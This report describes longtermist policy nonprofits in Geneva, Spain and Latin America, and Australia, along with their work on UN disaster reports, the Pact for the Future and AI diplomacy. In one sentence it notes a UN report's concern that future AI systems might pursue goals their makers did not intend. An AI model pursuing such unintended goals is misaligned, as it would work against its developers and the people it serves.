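# Longtermist policy organizations outside the United States and United Kingdom

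## What are these organizations, and why did they start outside Washington and London?

Longtermist policy organizations are small nonprofits that try to persuade governments and international bodies to protect future generations and prepare for catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilization. Most of the early ones worked on national policy in the United States or the United Kingdom. Since about 2021, a few have started elsewhere, including the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, "Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks") in Spain and Latin America, and Good Ancestors in Australia.

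### The ideas behind the groups

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. Governments already reason in a similar way about nuclear waste. According to *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by the Oxford-based Global Priorities Project, officials assessing storage have looked as far as a million years ahead. Longtermists want similar care taken with any risk that could cut humanity's future short.

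An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of civilization. An engineered virus that left some people alive but unable to rebuild society would count. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible, often defined as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. An asteroid could pose either risk, depending on its size. The Global Priorities Project cites a rule of thumb from the US National Academy of Sciences that an asteroid 1.5 km across would probably kill 10% of the world's population, and one 10 km across would kill everybody. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, as anything that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide. It sets no threshold of deaths, so even a financial crisis could count.

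The difference between the two kinds of risk matters to longtermists because of an argument by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. In ordinary risk analysis, the value of a precaution is the chance that it works multiplied by the harm it averts. When the harm is the loss of the whole future, even a tiny chance of success is worth a great deal.

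The Global Priorities Project presented this argument cautiously, noting that survivors of a 99% catastrophe might never recover and that people reasonably disagree about the ethics. It added a less demanding argument, based on fairness between generations, that if future people deserve as much protection as people alive now, a catastrophe that leaves them nothing clearly fails them. This second argument doesn't require calculations over billions of years, and it is similar to the sustainable development norms that governments already accept.

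Effective altruism, the movement from which most of these groups grew, uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its local branches do ordinary things. Effective Altruism Sydney, for instance, invited people to *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws*, a workshop with Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors on writing submissions to the government.

### A forerunner paid for by Finland

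Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funded the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, four years before the Simon Institute opened. Three workshops at the University of Oxford and the ministry in Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, which over 50 researchers and policymakers helped narrow to three. One was to develop rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Another was to plan and rehearse internationally for a severe engineered pandemic. The last was to build support for reducing existential risk, with options ranging from declarations and training courses to political representation for future generations and a dedicated UN office.

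The later groups took up several of these ideas, and some of the same people were involved. Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the report, gave feedback on the Simon Institute's founding announcement, and Catherine Rhodes, whom the report's writers thanked, joined the institute's board. The announcement, *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021), lists a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness among the institute's first projects. It does not present the exercise as a follow-up to the Finnish-funded work, and in such a small field the overlap may mean only that people knew one another.

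### Which groups count, and how the three began

This comparison covers groups that are based outside the United States and the United Kingdom, were founded out of concern for future generations or existential risk, and put proposals to governments or international bodies. It excludes the Global Priorities Project because of its location, and it excludes university centres anywhere that study these risks but don't lobby.

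Good Ancestors easily meets the test. In a submission to Australia's Department of Home Affairs, it called itself a charity "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". ORCG meets it less obviously, because its Spanish-language strategy document refers to the survival and well-being of humanity without using the word longtermism. The Simon Institute came to meet the test over time. Stauffer and Seifert initially planned to train officials and bring them together, with no policy recommendations or campaigns "in the foreseeable future". By 2025, according to Digital Watch's profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute was recommending designs for new UN bodies on AI.

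ORCG started as a volunteer project during the COVID-19 pandemic, when García, Sevilla and Aristizábal built a Spanish-language website on catastrophic risks and interviewed the directors of six organizations in Spain's civil protection system. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) later announced a paid team with three months of funding. Good Ancestors traces back to the first grants round of the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced in late 2021, which paid for exploratory lobbying in Australia on biosecurity and existential safety. Nathan Ashby, Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings set up an Institute For Effective Policy, according to Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that the project "turned into Good Ancestors" after some difficulties.

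| | Simon Institute | ORCG | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Geneva | Spain and Latin America | Australia |
| Founding year | 2021 | 2023, after a volunteer project | By 2022, after a grant in 2021 |
| Founders | Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer | Jaime Sevilla and Juan García, with Ángela María Aristizábal in the volunteer phase | Nathan Sherburn and Bradley Tjandra; Greg Sadler led the policy work |
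| Audience | Diplomats and international civil servants, mainly around the UN | Officials in 20 countries, and EU lawmakers | Federal ministers, members of parliament and departments |
| First subjects | Decision-making under uncertainty; pandemic preparedness | Food supply in a nuclear winter; epidemic detection; AI regulation in Spain | Catastrophic disasters, including pandemics |
| Present focus (date of latest account) | Frontier AI diplomacy (2025) | Four workstreams, with pandemics, risk management and AI among the subjects (end of 2024) | AI safety, about 80% of effort (2025) |

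All three began by working on a wide range of hazards, and two have since moved most of their effort to AI. The Simon Institute now concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Good Ancestors' 80% figure comes from its own funding appeal. ORCG kept a broader programme, but it had money through 2025 only for its AI work and warned that its other subjects were short of funds (ORCG, 2024).

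### Reasons for working elsewhere

The founders' backgrounds partly explain where these organizations started. García and colleagues chose Spain because all three spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived there. Seifert and Stauffer had lived in Geneva since 2014. The founders worked on the governments and institutions they already knew. Their strategic arguments have to be read with that in mind, but may still be good.

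All of these organizations give neglect as a reason for starting where they did. Stauffer and Seifert observed that existing longtermist policy groups worked on national policy in the US or the UK and only marginally in the EU. ORCG argued in its theory of change (a document setting out how an organization expects its work to produce results) that additional work achieves more where nobody has yet looked, because the best opportunities are still available. Its staff had found several in nine months and inferred that there were many more in Latin America and in almost every other overlooked region. Donors have made the same case for Australia. One grantmaker writing on Manifund, a website where funders explain their grants in public, thought Australian policy was undervalued because most donors live in the UK and US, and guessed that it takes fewer people to influence a small country.

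Neglect alone is a weak argument for working in a field because it doesn't show how much anyone could gain there, so the groups add that particular countries have particular advantages. ORCG's best example concerns an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which soot, ash or dust from a nuclear war, huge eruption or asteroid impact suddenly dims sunlight and cuts harvests worldwide. ORCG relies on climate modelling by Xia and colleagues, which puts Argentina and Uruguay among the few countries that could still feed their people and perhaps export food, a role that lobbying in Washington cannot prepare Argentine agriculture for.

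Other advantages come from timing or exposure to risk. Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, as negotiators finished the EU's AI law, so Spanish officials had more influence than usual for those six months. Central and South America are a hotspot for new infectious diseases and have three laboratories at the highest level of biological containment, in Brazil and Argentina, without uniform rules across countries. ORCG also sees its scale as an advantage, since its territory covers 20 countries and about 680 million people. It cites a common language as another asset, although one of the 20 countries is Brazil, where most people speak Portuguese.

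The argument from joint action starts with the economics of public goods. If a country with 1% of the world's people pays to prevent a global catastrophe, it bears the whole cost but gets roughly 1% of the benefit, so it has reason to wait for others to pay. Future generations, who would gain most, have no vote. The Global Priorities Project gave these as reasons why states spend too little on existential risk, and added that people are bad at scaling their concern to the size of a problem. In a 1992 study, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively.

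International agreements can overcome the temptation to wait. Nearly every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although no central body enforces it. If such agreements are the remedy, somebody has to talk to the governments that would sign them, and Stauffer and Seifert chose Geneva partly because almost all governments keep missions there. The same economics is awkward for groups in smaller countries, however, because a smaller country gets a smaller share of the benefit from prevention and so has a stronger excuse for leaving prevention to others.

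Finally, proposals have to fit the institutions that will carry them out. ORCG holds that generic recommendations can be useless or even counterproductive, and that officials listen to people they have learned to trust, which requires spending time in one region. It adds that translation is not enough, because a message also has to address the listener's interests and needs. Few people who have worked with a ministry would dispute this, but it is an argument for local knowledge, which a government could get from its own universities if they took up the subject.

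### The objection that power lies elsewhere

A handful of governments and companies hold much of the power over these risks, and even a perfect disaster plan in Australia or Uruguay would not change their decisions. The United States and Russia hold more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, according to the Global Priorities Project, and only those two could fight the largest kind of nuclear war. A few firms, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems.

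Some supporters acknowledge this. The Manifund grantmaker who favoured Australia conceded that many countries have more immediate international influence. Another, commenting on Manifund's *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* page, liked ORCG's staff and could easily imagine its projects changing policy, even in countries beyond those it targeted. But the commenter still wondered how much the "95th percentile version" of that success would improve catastrophic risk outcomes. That is harder to establish than whether a ministry adopted a proposal, and a group can be very successful at getting proposals adopted without establishing it.

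One reply is that small countries can set examples. The Manifund grantmaker pointed to plain tobacco packaging, which began in Australia and has since spread to more than 20 countries. The parallel is imperfect because the tobacco law directly benefited Australia by improving its own smokers' health, whereas a law restraining AI developers based abroad depends on those developers caring about the Australian market. The argument is stronger for Spain, because EU rules bind any company that wants to sell in the EU. Sevilla and colleagues hoped that Spain's early trials of the AI law would shape practice well beyond its borders.

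Another reply is that these countries can influence others through diplomacy. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* (2025), Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, argued that "middle powers like Australia" help shape the global discussion and strengthen safety measures. ORCG cites autonomous weapons as a precedent. In February 2023 nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean called for talks on a binding treaty, and Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico then helped sponsor the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. These countries got the matter discussed, but a resolution does not bind the states that build the weapons. A Good Ancestors advocate who posts online as Greg S also warned that it would "meaningfully harm global efforts" if Australia pulled in the wrong direction.

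The objection applies much more strongly to preventing catastrophes than to preparing for them. Argentina cannot stop a nuclear war between other countries, but it can decide which crops to plant after one, and its own people would be the first to benefit. ORCG makes this point, arguing that no country can protect all of humanity, so every country must be ready to protect its own citizens. The case for local work is therefore strongest for food, disease surveillance and disaster planning. It is weaker for AI, where two of the three groups now put most of their effort. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* argues that if the frontier labs are unlikely to deal with the risks at their source, Australia needs its own measures. That justifies defences at home, and perhaps more diplomacy, but it gives the Australian government no power over the labs.

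### Five steps by which policy changes

ORCG describes five steps from an idea to a working policy. These steps apply equally well to the other groups and let readers compare results that each group reports in its own way.

1. Agenda: the group uses a window of opportunity to bring the subject before decision-makers.
2. Understanding: officials, many of whom have never met the idea of a global catastrophic risk, learn enough to make an informed decision.
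3. Adoption: the government writes the risk or the proposal into a law, a national disaster plan or another official strategy.
4. Implementation: ministries and agencies do what the document requires, while the group follows up.
5. Transfer: other countries or international bodies copy the measure.

Adjacent stages of policy influence are hard to distinguish. In Argentina, for example, Torres, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* that a technical commission included ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its work manual as part of preparing the national disaster plan for 2024–2030. The commission did more than hear ORCG's views, but a manual is a working document, and adoption would require the plan itself to cover the risk.

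Reaching a step also doesn't prove that the group caused it, since the government may have been heading that way already, or ten organizations may have asked for the same clause. Counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group, needs separate evidence, such as a dated draft, an official's own account or wording that appears in no other submission. The steps don't show whether the danger has fallen either, because a government can adopt and carry out a measure that protects hardly anyone.

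## What did the Simon Institute bring to the UN's work on risk and future generations?

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, who had founded Geneva's effective altruism group six years earlier, started the Simon Institute in March 2021 to connect researchers who study catastrophic risks with the diplomats and international civil servants who might use their work. Within three years the institute was also writing for the UN. It co-wrote two reports for the UN's disaster office and commented on the plans that led to the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments that world leaders adopted in September 2024.

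### Workshops, dinners and introductions

Stauffer and Seifert saw policymaking as a long argument in which people gradually reach agreement by dealing with one another. They thought a newcomer could achieve little by publishing recommendations before officials knew and trusted the newcomer. Public attention could backfire on an organization too small to handle it, and even a proposal that governments accepted would need years of follow-through. The founders therefore decided to build relationships first, in small groups and through personal contacts. They planned their training jointly with bodies diplomats already knew, such as the UN Institute for Training and Research. They kept effective altruism out of their branding to avoid reputational damage and political quarrels, but put "longterm governance" in the institute's name because they thought concern for future generations was already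 respectable.

The Simon Institute is named after Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited attention and knowledge. The founders thought officials faced the same limits. Research centres already supplied plenty of information about catastrophic risks, but policymakers had little time or training to use it. The institute planned to help them weigh unlikely but severe outcomes, conflicting aims and uncertain evidence. More than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers had suggested a demand for this, although the interviews may have overstated it because few people turn down free help.

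The founders gave themselves 24 months to show first signs of impact, after which their board could close the institute. They planned to check whether policymakers used what they had learned and understood catastrophic risks better, and whether the institute's research passed peer review, but none of these tests required a change in policy. Stauffer and Seifert expected most of their impact to come 5 to 20 years later. That timescale is realistic for the UN, but it makes failure hard to detect.

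By its own count, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance facilitated 18 events in its first year, drew 504 participants, published 14 texts and built a database of 270 key contacts. Its most consequential event was probably a workshop series with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER asked the institute to help design the workshops for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists in disarmament and disaster reduction. Afterwards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a global federation of scientific bodies, said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. Both later published a report with the institute.

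A dinner in November 2021 shows how the institute valued its own work. Biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were coming to Geneva for a meeting of the member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and the Simon Institute seated them with senior delegates and officials. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A sympathetic grantmaker in the field said they would have paid about $50,000 for it, but that doesn't show that any delegation changed its position. The institute called its own impact estimates educated guesses at best.

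Its pandemic exercise went less well. Staff had designed a three-hour simulation on the governance of an engineered outbreak, but COVID-19 pushed UN events online, diplomats couldn't spare the time, and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The institute concluded that it would have to work within officials' own training programmes instead of inviting them to its events.

### What officials resisted

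Talk of existential risk put off the more optimistic officials, who wanted to concentrate on progress. Many officials also thought the proposed remedies relied on a techno-utopian outlook that didn't fit their idea of living sustainably within the planet's limits. The institute found that officials understood probability less well than it had expected. They asked why they should worry about unlikely events when nearly everything already happening looked dangerous.

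That is a reasonable question, and better training in statistics doesn't settle it. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, and several present causes of death kill more. Nobody can check the one in 1,000 estimate. Longtermists reply that future people would lose too, but this persuades only people who already accept longtermist ethics.

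The institute changed its language to suit each audience, framing catastrophic risk in terms of security for some UN bodies and in terms of development, sustainability or human rights for others. It admitted that this could cause confusion. Researchers found some of its wording insufficiently technical, and officials found some of it too theoretical. It also talked about managing risk in general rather than about AI or engineered pathogens, partly to avoid looking partisan. COVID-19 and the nuclear fears that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 helped the institute because officials could now picture something worse.

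The institute's best opening came in September 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for renewing international cooperation. He proposed stronger representation for future generations, a Global Risk Report every five years, and an Emergency Platform to bring governments and other organizations together during a worldwide crisis. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* quotes his call for states to prepare for more extreme, "or even existential", threats than the pandemic. Some officials had resisted this vocabulary when it came from the institute, a small nonprofit, but now the Secretary-General was using it. The institute judged 17 of the plan's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals and made them its main focus.

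### Two reports for the disaster office

The institute's first long contribution was *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page study for UNDRR with Stauffer as lead author. It informed the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the agreement under which governments try to reduce disaster losses between 2015 and 2030. According to the study's abstract, the risks of new technologies were once small compared with their benefits, but no longer are. The abstract says a global worst case is increasingly likely because biotechnology and AI change faster than governments can learn to manage them, and because people use them carelessly or maliciously.

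Stauffer and his co-authors argued that existential risk and technological hazards already fall within the Sendai Framework, so disaster agencies could start work without waiting for a new treaty. They mainly asked for "risk-informed development", which means weighing such dangers when deciding which technologies and infrastructure to build, as well as preparing for disasters. This approach was shrewd, since officials find it easier to use powers they already have. But a subject can fall within an agency's mandate and still get no staff or money. The claim that an existential catastrophe is becoming more likely is also hard to test, because none has happened.

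The second report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), appeared in September 2023 and examined which known hazards could grow into global or existential catastrophes. The team started from a list of 302 hazards, from pesticides to tsunamis, that UNDRR and the International Science Council had compiled. They reviewed publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR about which hazards could escalate, and how. The analysis used 254 responses. The team also held two online consultations, one in September 2022 to get criticism of the approach before the survey and one in March 2023 to discuss the results.

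The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers, then chose the ten that the highest share of respondents thought could escalate, counting only those who gave an opinion on that hazard. The share was 100% for international armed conflict (26 yes, 0 no) and 49% for flash floods (38 yes, 39 no).

| Type | Hazard | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles dim sunlight and cut harvests, perhaps for a decade or more |
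| Biological | Deadly pandemics | Natural or engineered diseases overwhelm health systems and economies |
| Biological | Antimicrobial resistance | Drugs stop working, so outbreaks grow into epidemics |
| Biological | Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and lost oxygen damage fisheries and contaminate seafood |
| Technological | Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke blocks sunlight, and up to 5 billion people could starve |
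| Technological | Radiation agents | Fallout or reactor accidents contaminate large areas for long periods |
| Technological | Infrastructure disruption | Failures spread through power and communication networks |
| Technological | Hazards of internet-connected devices | Attacks disrupt health care, banking, transport and energy |
| Social | International armed conflict | More countries join a war, which could turn nuclear |
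| Social | Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution and damaged land feed further instability |

Respondents pointed out that the 302 hazards included neither climate change nor AI, and the authors added both in a separate category. They described climate change as an amplifier that worsens extreme weather, food shortages, pandemics and conflict, and makes it harder to pay for protection against other hazards. They treated AI as a "transformative process" that could magnify many hazards, for instance by helping people design pathogens or escalating a military crisis. They also called it an existential risk in its own right, because future systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend.

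The paper identified ten characteristics shared across the whole set of hazards, including exponential growth, global reach and the power to overwhelm emergency services. It matched each to a weakness in government and a past disaster. The slow response to Ebola in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, for example, illustrated poor preparation for hazards that grow exponentially. The paper concluded that governments should plan for the hazards most able to escalate as well as the most frequent ones, and look for "circuit-breaker" measures that could stop a disaster from spreading. It added that responsibility should probably lie with the centre of government, because disaster agencies already have enough to do.

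These recommendations are sensible, but the survey does little to support them. The agreement score leaves out everyone who gave no opinion, so armed conflict scored 100% based on answers from about a tenth of respondents. Five answers, all yes, would have produced the same score. The paper calls its ten hazards the "most reported", but more people named flash floods than armed conflict. Agreement that a hazard could escalate also doesn't show how likely or deadly that would be. Only about 1% of respondents came from the Middle East and North Africa, and specialists may overrate the hazard they study.

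The results look uneven too. The paper puts the toll of a global catastrophe at 100 times that of COVID-19 or more. Its account of algal blooms describes dead fish, poisoned shellfish and economic losses, which are serious but far below that scale. Yet none of the nine hazards from space made the list of ten, not even an asteroid impact. The paper also gives a one in six chance per century of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more, but such an eruption would not necessarily be a global catastrophe. Tambora's eruption in 1815 was that large and killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

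The report included AI even though it had not passed the test that the ten hazards passed. Respondents could not score AI because it was not on the list, and the report does not give the number who suggested it. The literature review supported including it, but covered only publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk, whose authors tend to worry about AI already. The Simon Institute paid for both the review and the survey, and its two founders were among the seven authors. The concern about AI may still be right, and authors from UNDRR and the International Science Council put their names to it. But the report is better evidence that UN officials would discuss AI as a catastrophic risk than that disaster experts had independently ranked it as one.

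UNDRR followed up with an event it called a *Global Risk Dialogue*, where its senior staff and Stauffer discussed the findings and called on researchers to study hazards that could set off a global catastrophe. This counts as "understanding" on the five-step scale.

UNDRR and the International Science Council were already revising the official list of hazards in 2023, when Stauffer and colleagues proposed two additions. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that both bodies commissioned, still cites the 2020 version of the list and mentions no entry for AI or climate change. This suggests that UNDRR published the argument for the additions but did not add them to the list.

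Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani, who work at CSER, also co-wrote the 2023 report. UNDRR and the Science Council had asked for their review as background to that report, but it came out two years later. The most useful part of the review covers who is responsible for each risk. Governments manage these risks one hazard at a time, and the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons are among the most developed arrangements. Even for those weapons, Sundaram and Mani found it unclear whether anyone plans for global disasters. They found notable gaps in the arrangements for AI.

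They also measured how geographically concentrated the field is. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for 64.8% of the academic literature, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. Sundaram and Mani say that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University. The imbalance still gives diplomats from other regions some reason to ask whose concerns they are adopting.

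### From the Secretary-General's proposals to the Pact for the Future

In 2023 Guterres developed his plan in a series of policy briefs, and the Simon Institute began to make the policy recommendations its founders had put off. In August, its *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023) recommended that the UN appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, adopt a declaration on future generations and raise its ambitions for the Futures Lab, a network of UN staff who work on foresight. A month later, according to Digital Watch, the institute held a workshop on new technologies with that network.

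The institute also joined a submission on what the first draft of the Pact should contain. Future of Climate Cooperation led the submission, and signatories included Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the International Chamber of Commerce. The submission's first request was that the Pact define future generations separately from youth. The distinction matters because young people can already speak for themselves and will soon vote. If a text treats the two as one group, governments can meet a promise to future generations by funding a youth programme.

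World leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024, together with a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact that covers AI. Several of the institute's recommendations appear in these texts in some form, but most were Secretary-General Guterres's ideas before the institute endorsed them. Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt describe four global steps that he proposed in his first brief, starting with the envoy. That brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (United Nations, 2023), came out in March, five months before Estier's reply.

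The Declaration is weak on the envoy. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* reproduces its text, in which member states "take note of" the proposal. In UN usage that phrase signals neither approval nor disapproval, so the Declaration left Guterres free to appoint someone but gave him no instruction or money to do so.

The Declaration was a clearer success, though it was less novel than Guterres suggested when he said that states were committing themselves for the first time to take their descendants' interests into account in today's decisions. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and that nearly 400 General Assembly resolutions already mentioned them. The 2024 text had more political weight, because heads of state and government adopted it and agreed to review it in 2028. *Who Could Be the Special Envoy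 for Future Generations?* (2024), a Stimson Center article written weeks after the summit, describes hard negotiations in which states contested every sentence for months.

The *UN Global Risk Report* needed much less diplomacy. UN staff gathered data for it during 2024 and have since published it. The risks it covers include a new pandemic, biological risks, AI and the concentration of power through technology, all of which longtermist groups had long wanted the UN to take seriously. But the proposal for the report dates from 2021, before the institute had written anything for the UN, and the credits name only Guterres's report *Our Common Agenda* as the source of the idea.

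The proposal for an Emergency Platform made less progress. In his second policy brief, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*, Guterres argued that global shocks had outgrown the system for managing them. Kosolapova explains that the platform would let the UN bring the right participants together quickly and predictably. The institute responded to this brief too, in Estier's *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2* (2023). In Action 54 of the Pact, states promised to strengthen the international response to complex global shocks, which repeats the brief's title but not its subtitle, "An Emergency Platform". That aim alone gives the Secretary-General no new procedure for the next crisis.

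The language on existential risk survived best. In the opening part of the Pact, states acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", as quoted in the Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024). The Club of Rome, an association best known for its warnings about the limits to economic growth, welcomed the words but called the commitments superficial and lacking in ambition. Both judgments are fair, because advocates in every UN member state can now quote their government a text that names existential risk, but the sentence does not oblige anyone to reduce it.

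### What governments have done since

In October 2024 the UN's policy chief, Guy Ryder, said that Guterres would appoint the envoy within weeks. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reported that by March 2025 Guterres was promising the appointment for later that year. Daniella Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, writes in *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) that member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and that it did not appear in the proposed budget for 2026. In August 2026 she reported that the appointment was still on hold. The UN blames its finances and UN80, a programme of internal reform.

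The delay illustrates the gap between the UN's promise to protect future generations and what it has done to keep it. Guterres's staff had finished the job description and budget proposal by July 2025, so only money and political will were missing. A new post with no immediate constituency is also easy to cut in favor of present needs when an organization is short of cash.

Guterres's office took on the task of setting up a network of staff responsible for future generations across the UN, with its first meeting planned for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, formed a group of supportive states to press for results. IISD (2026) reported that at a stocktaking meeting in July 2026, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock urged governments to safeguard the needs of future generations as they carried out the Pact.

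The next major deadline is the 2028 review, for which the Secretary-General must report on progress. In early 2026, the UN's *Paragraph 32(c)*, a page on its official tracker, listed the first step, collecting information from UN bodies, as not started and due at the end of March. Measures on future generations also have to compete with governments' other work under the Pact. The Stimson Center's *Pact Monitoring Toolkit for Pocantico* (2026) counts 361 commitments in the Pact and its annexes, of which 291 directly require leadership from member states.

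The European Union has moved faster. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presented as its contribution to the Pact. Tilbury contrasts the EU's named commissioner and planned progress report with the stalled post in New York. The strategy comes closest to transfer, the last of the five steps, but the EU mostly took up the idea of fairness between generations. The strategy covers foresight, education, housing, health care and regional inequality, and includes an index to track how generations fare. A longtermist could welcome all of it, but none of its three pillars is chiefly about preventing a global catastrophe.

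### Who brought existential risk into UN texts?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance does not claim credit for getting the term "existential risk" into the 2021 UN report *Our Common Agenda*. Its first-year review says that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, together with staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, helped introduce the term through personal contacts in Guterres's office. The institute was only six months old when the report came out, which is consistent with this account. However, the account is second-hand, and the institute is an ally of the people it credits.

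Other evidence suggests that Ord was one of many contributors. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper commissioned as a contribution to Guterres's report, thanks him in its acknowledgements alongside Sophie Howe, then Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, and people from The Elders, the World Future Council and the UN Development Programme. Some of them had argued for the rights of future generations long before the term "longtermism" existed. Ord's contribution was more likely the part about extinction and collapse. His book *The Precipice* was still in circulation at the UN before the summit, and *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a note from United Nations University, cites it.

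By the time diplomats negotiated the Pact, many organizations were asking for similar things. The School of International Futures submitted a statement asking that the Pact connect existential risk, foresight, wellbeing economics and youth engagement, among other subjects. The final wording doesn't show who influenced it. The Pact's phrase about risks "caused by the choices we make" resembles "Human choices drive risk", the opening chapter of the 2023 hazards report, but Guterres had used the

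words "the choices we make" two years earlier in *Our Common Agenda*, and the Pact's drafters worked from his proposals.

The Pact would probably have been much the same without the institute. The institute supported proposals that the Secretary-General already wanted, alongside larger organizations, and no dated draft shows that any clause in the final text originated with it. It may have helped keep the subject under discussion during the negotiations, as dozens of others did.

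Its influence on UNDRR was more substantial. The institute helped to run a workshop, UNDRR expressed an interest, and the two then published reports together. The institute paid for the survey on which the second report was based. Its influence is hard to separate from CSER's, because CSER researchers started the workshop series, co-wrote the hazards report and later produced the review. UNDRR might have obtained something similar from CSER alone. But somebody else would have had to find the money and the staff in Geneva, and the report would probably have come later or been thinner.

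### Does the UN matter for these risks?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it matters little, because the UN cannot force powerful states to do anything. Five of them can veto any Security Council action, and all five have nuclear weapons. Sundaram and Mani describe several arrangements that failed under pressure. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether its members comply. The International Health Regulations are legally binding, but during COVID-19 many countries applied them only in part or deliberately ignored them. If binding rules achieve so little, the sceptic has good reason to doubt that a declaration will achieve more.

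The institute claimed less for the UN than this objection implies. It called the UN "a source of symbolism" with some power to set agendas and design policy, and hoped that agreed language would help longtermists persuade national governments. Stauffer and Seifert added that international bodies give rivals a neutral place to talk, and that security concerns often constrain national policy. On this view, the UN is useful even if it can't compel governments to act, as long as they act outside the UN on what they agree there. The EU's fairness strategy is some evidence that they do, though it concerns a different part of the agenda.

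The best evidence that UN recommendations can lead to working systems concerns asteroids. In 2013 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space recommended better coordination, and two networks followed, one to detect dangerous objects and the other to plan missions against them. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and about a month later they put its chance of hitting the Earth above the agreed threshold of 1%. The first network therefore met, informed governments and coordinated further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025.

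But asteroids are an easy case because no country builds them or gains an advantage over its rivals from having one, and countries give up little by sharing telescope data. Nuclear weapons and frontier AI are valuable to the states and companies that have them, so an agreement to limit them asks the strongest members to give something up. The UN's record is good when governments already want the same outcome and need help organizing it. Reducing the risks that longtermists fear most would first require changing what the most powerful governments want, and a dinner in Geneva can help only a little with that.

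## Why did the Simon Institute turn to AI diplomacy, and what followed?

In 2023 the Simon Institute narrowed its work from global catastrophic risks in general to the governance of AI, which it had come to see as one of the most consequential technologies of our time, according to Digital Watch. AI's importance alone doesn't explain why a small group in Geneva should set aside pandemics and disaster planning. The institute gave a more practical explanation in its submission to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology and AI that governments later attached to the Pact for the Future.

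*The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* describes three workshops on "future-proofing" the UN that the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held over six months. Academics, national delegates, company staff and international civil servants took part, and AI governance emerged as an important subject for the Compact. Staff then read what other organizations had submitted by the end of January 2023 and looked for a topic that would complement those submissions. They chose foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The workshops are some evidence of demand for work on AI governance, although the institute organized them itself.

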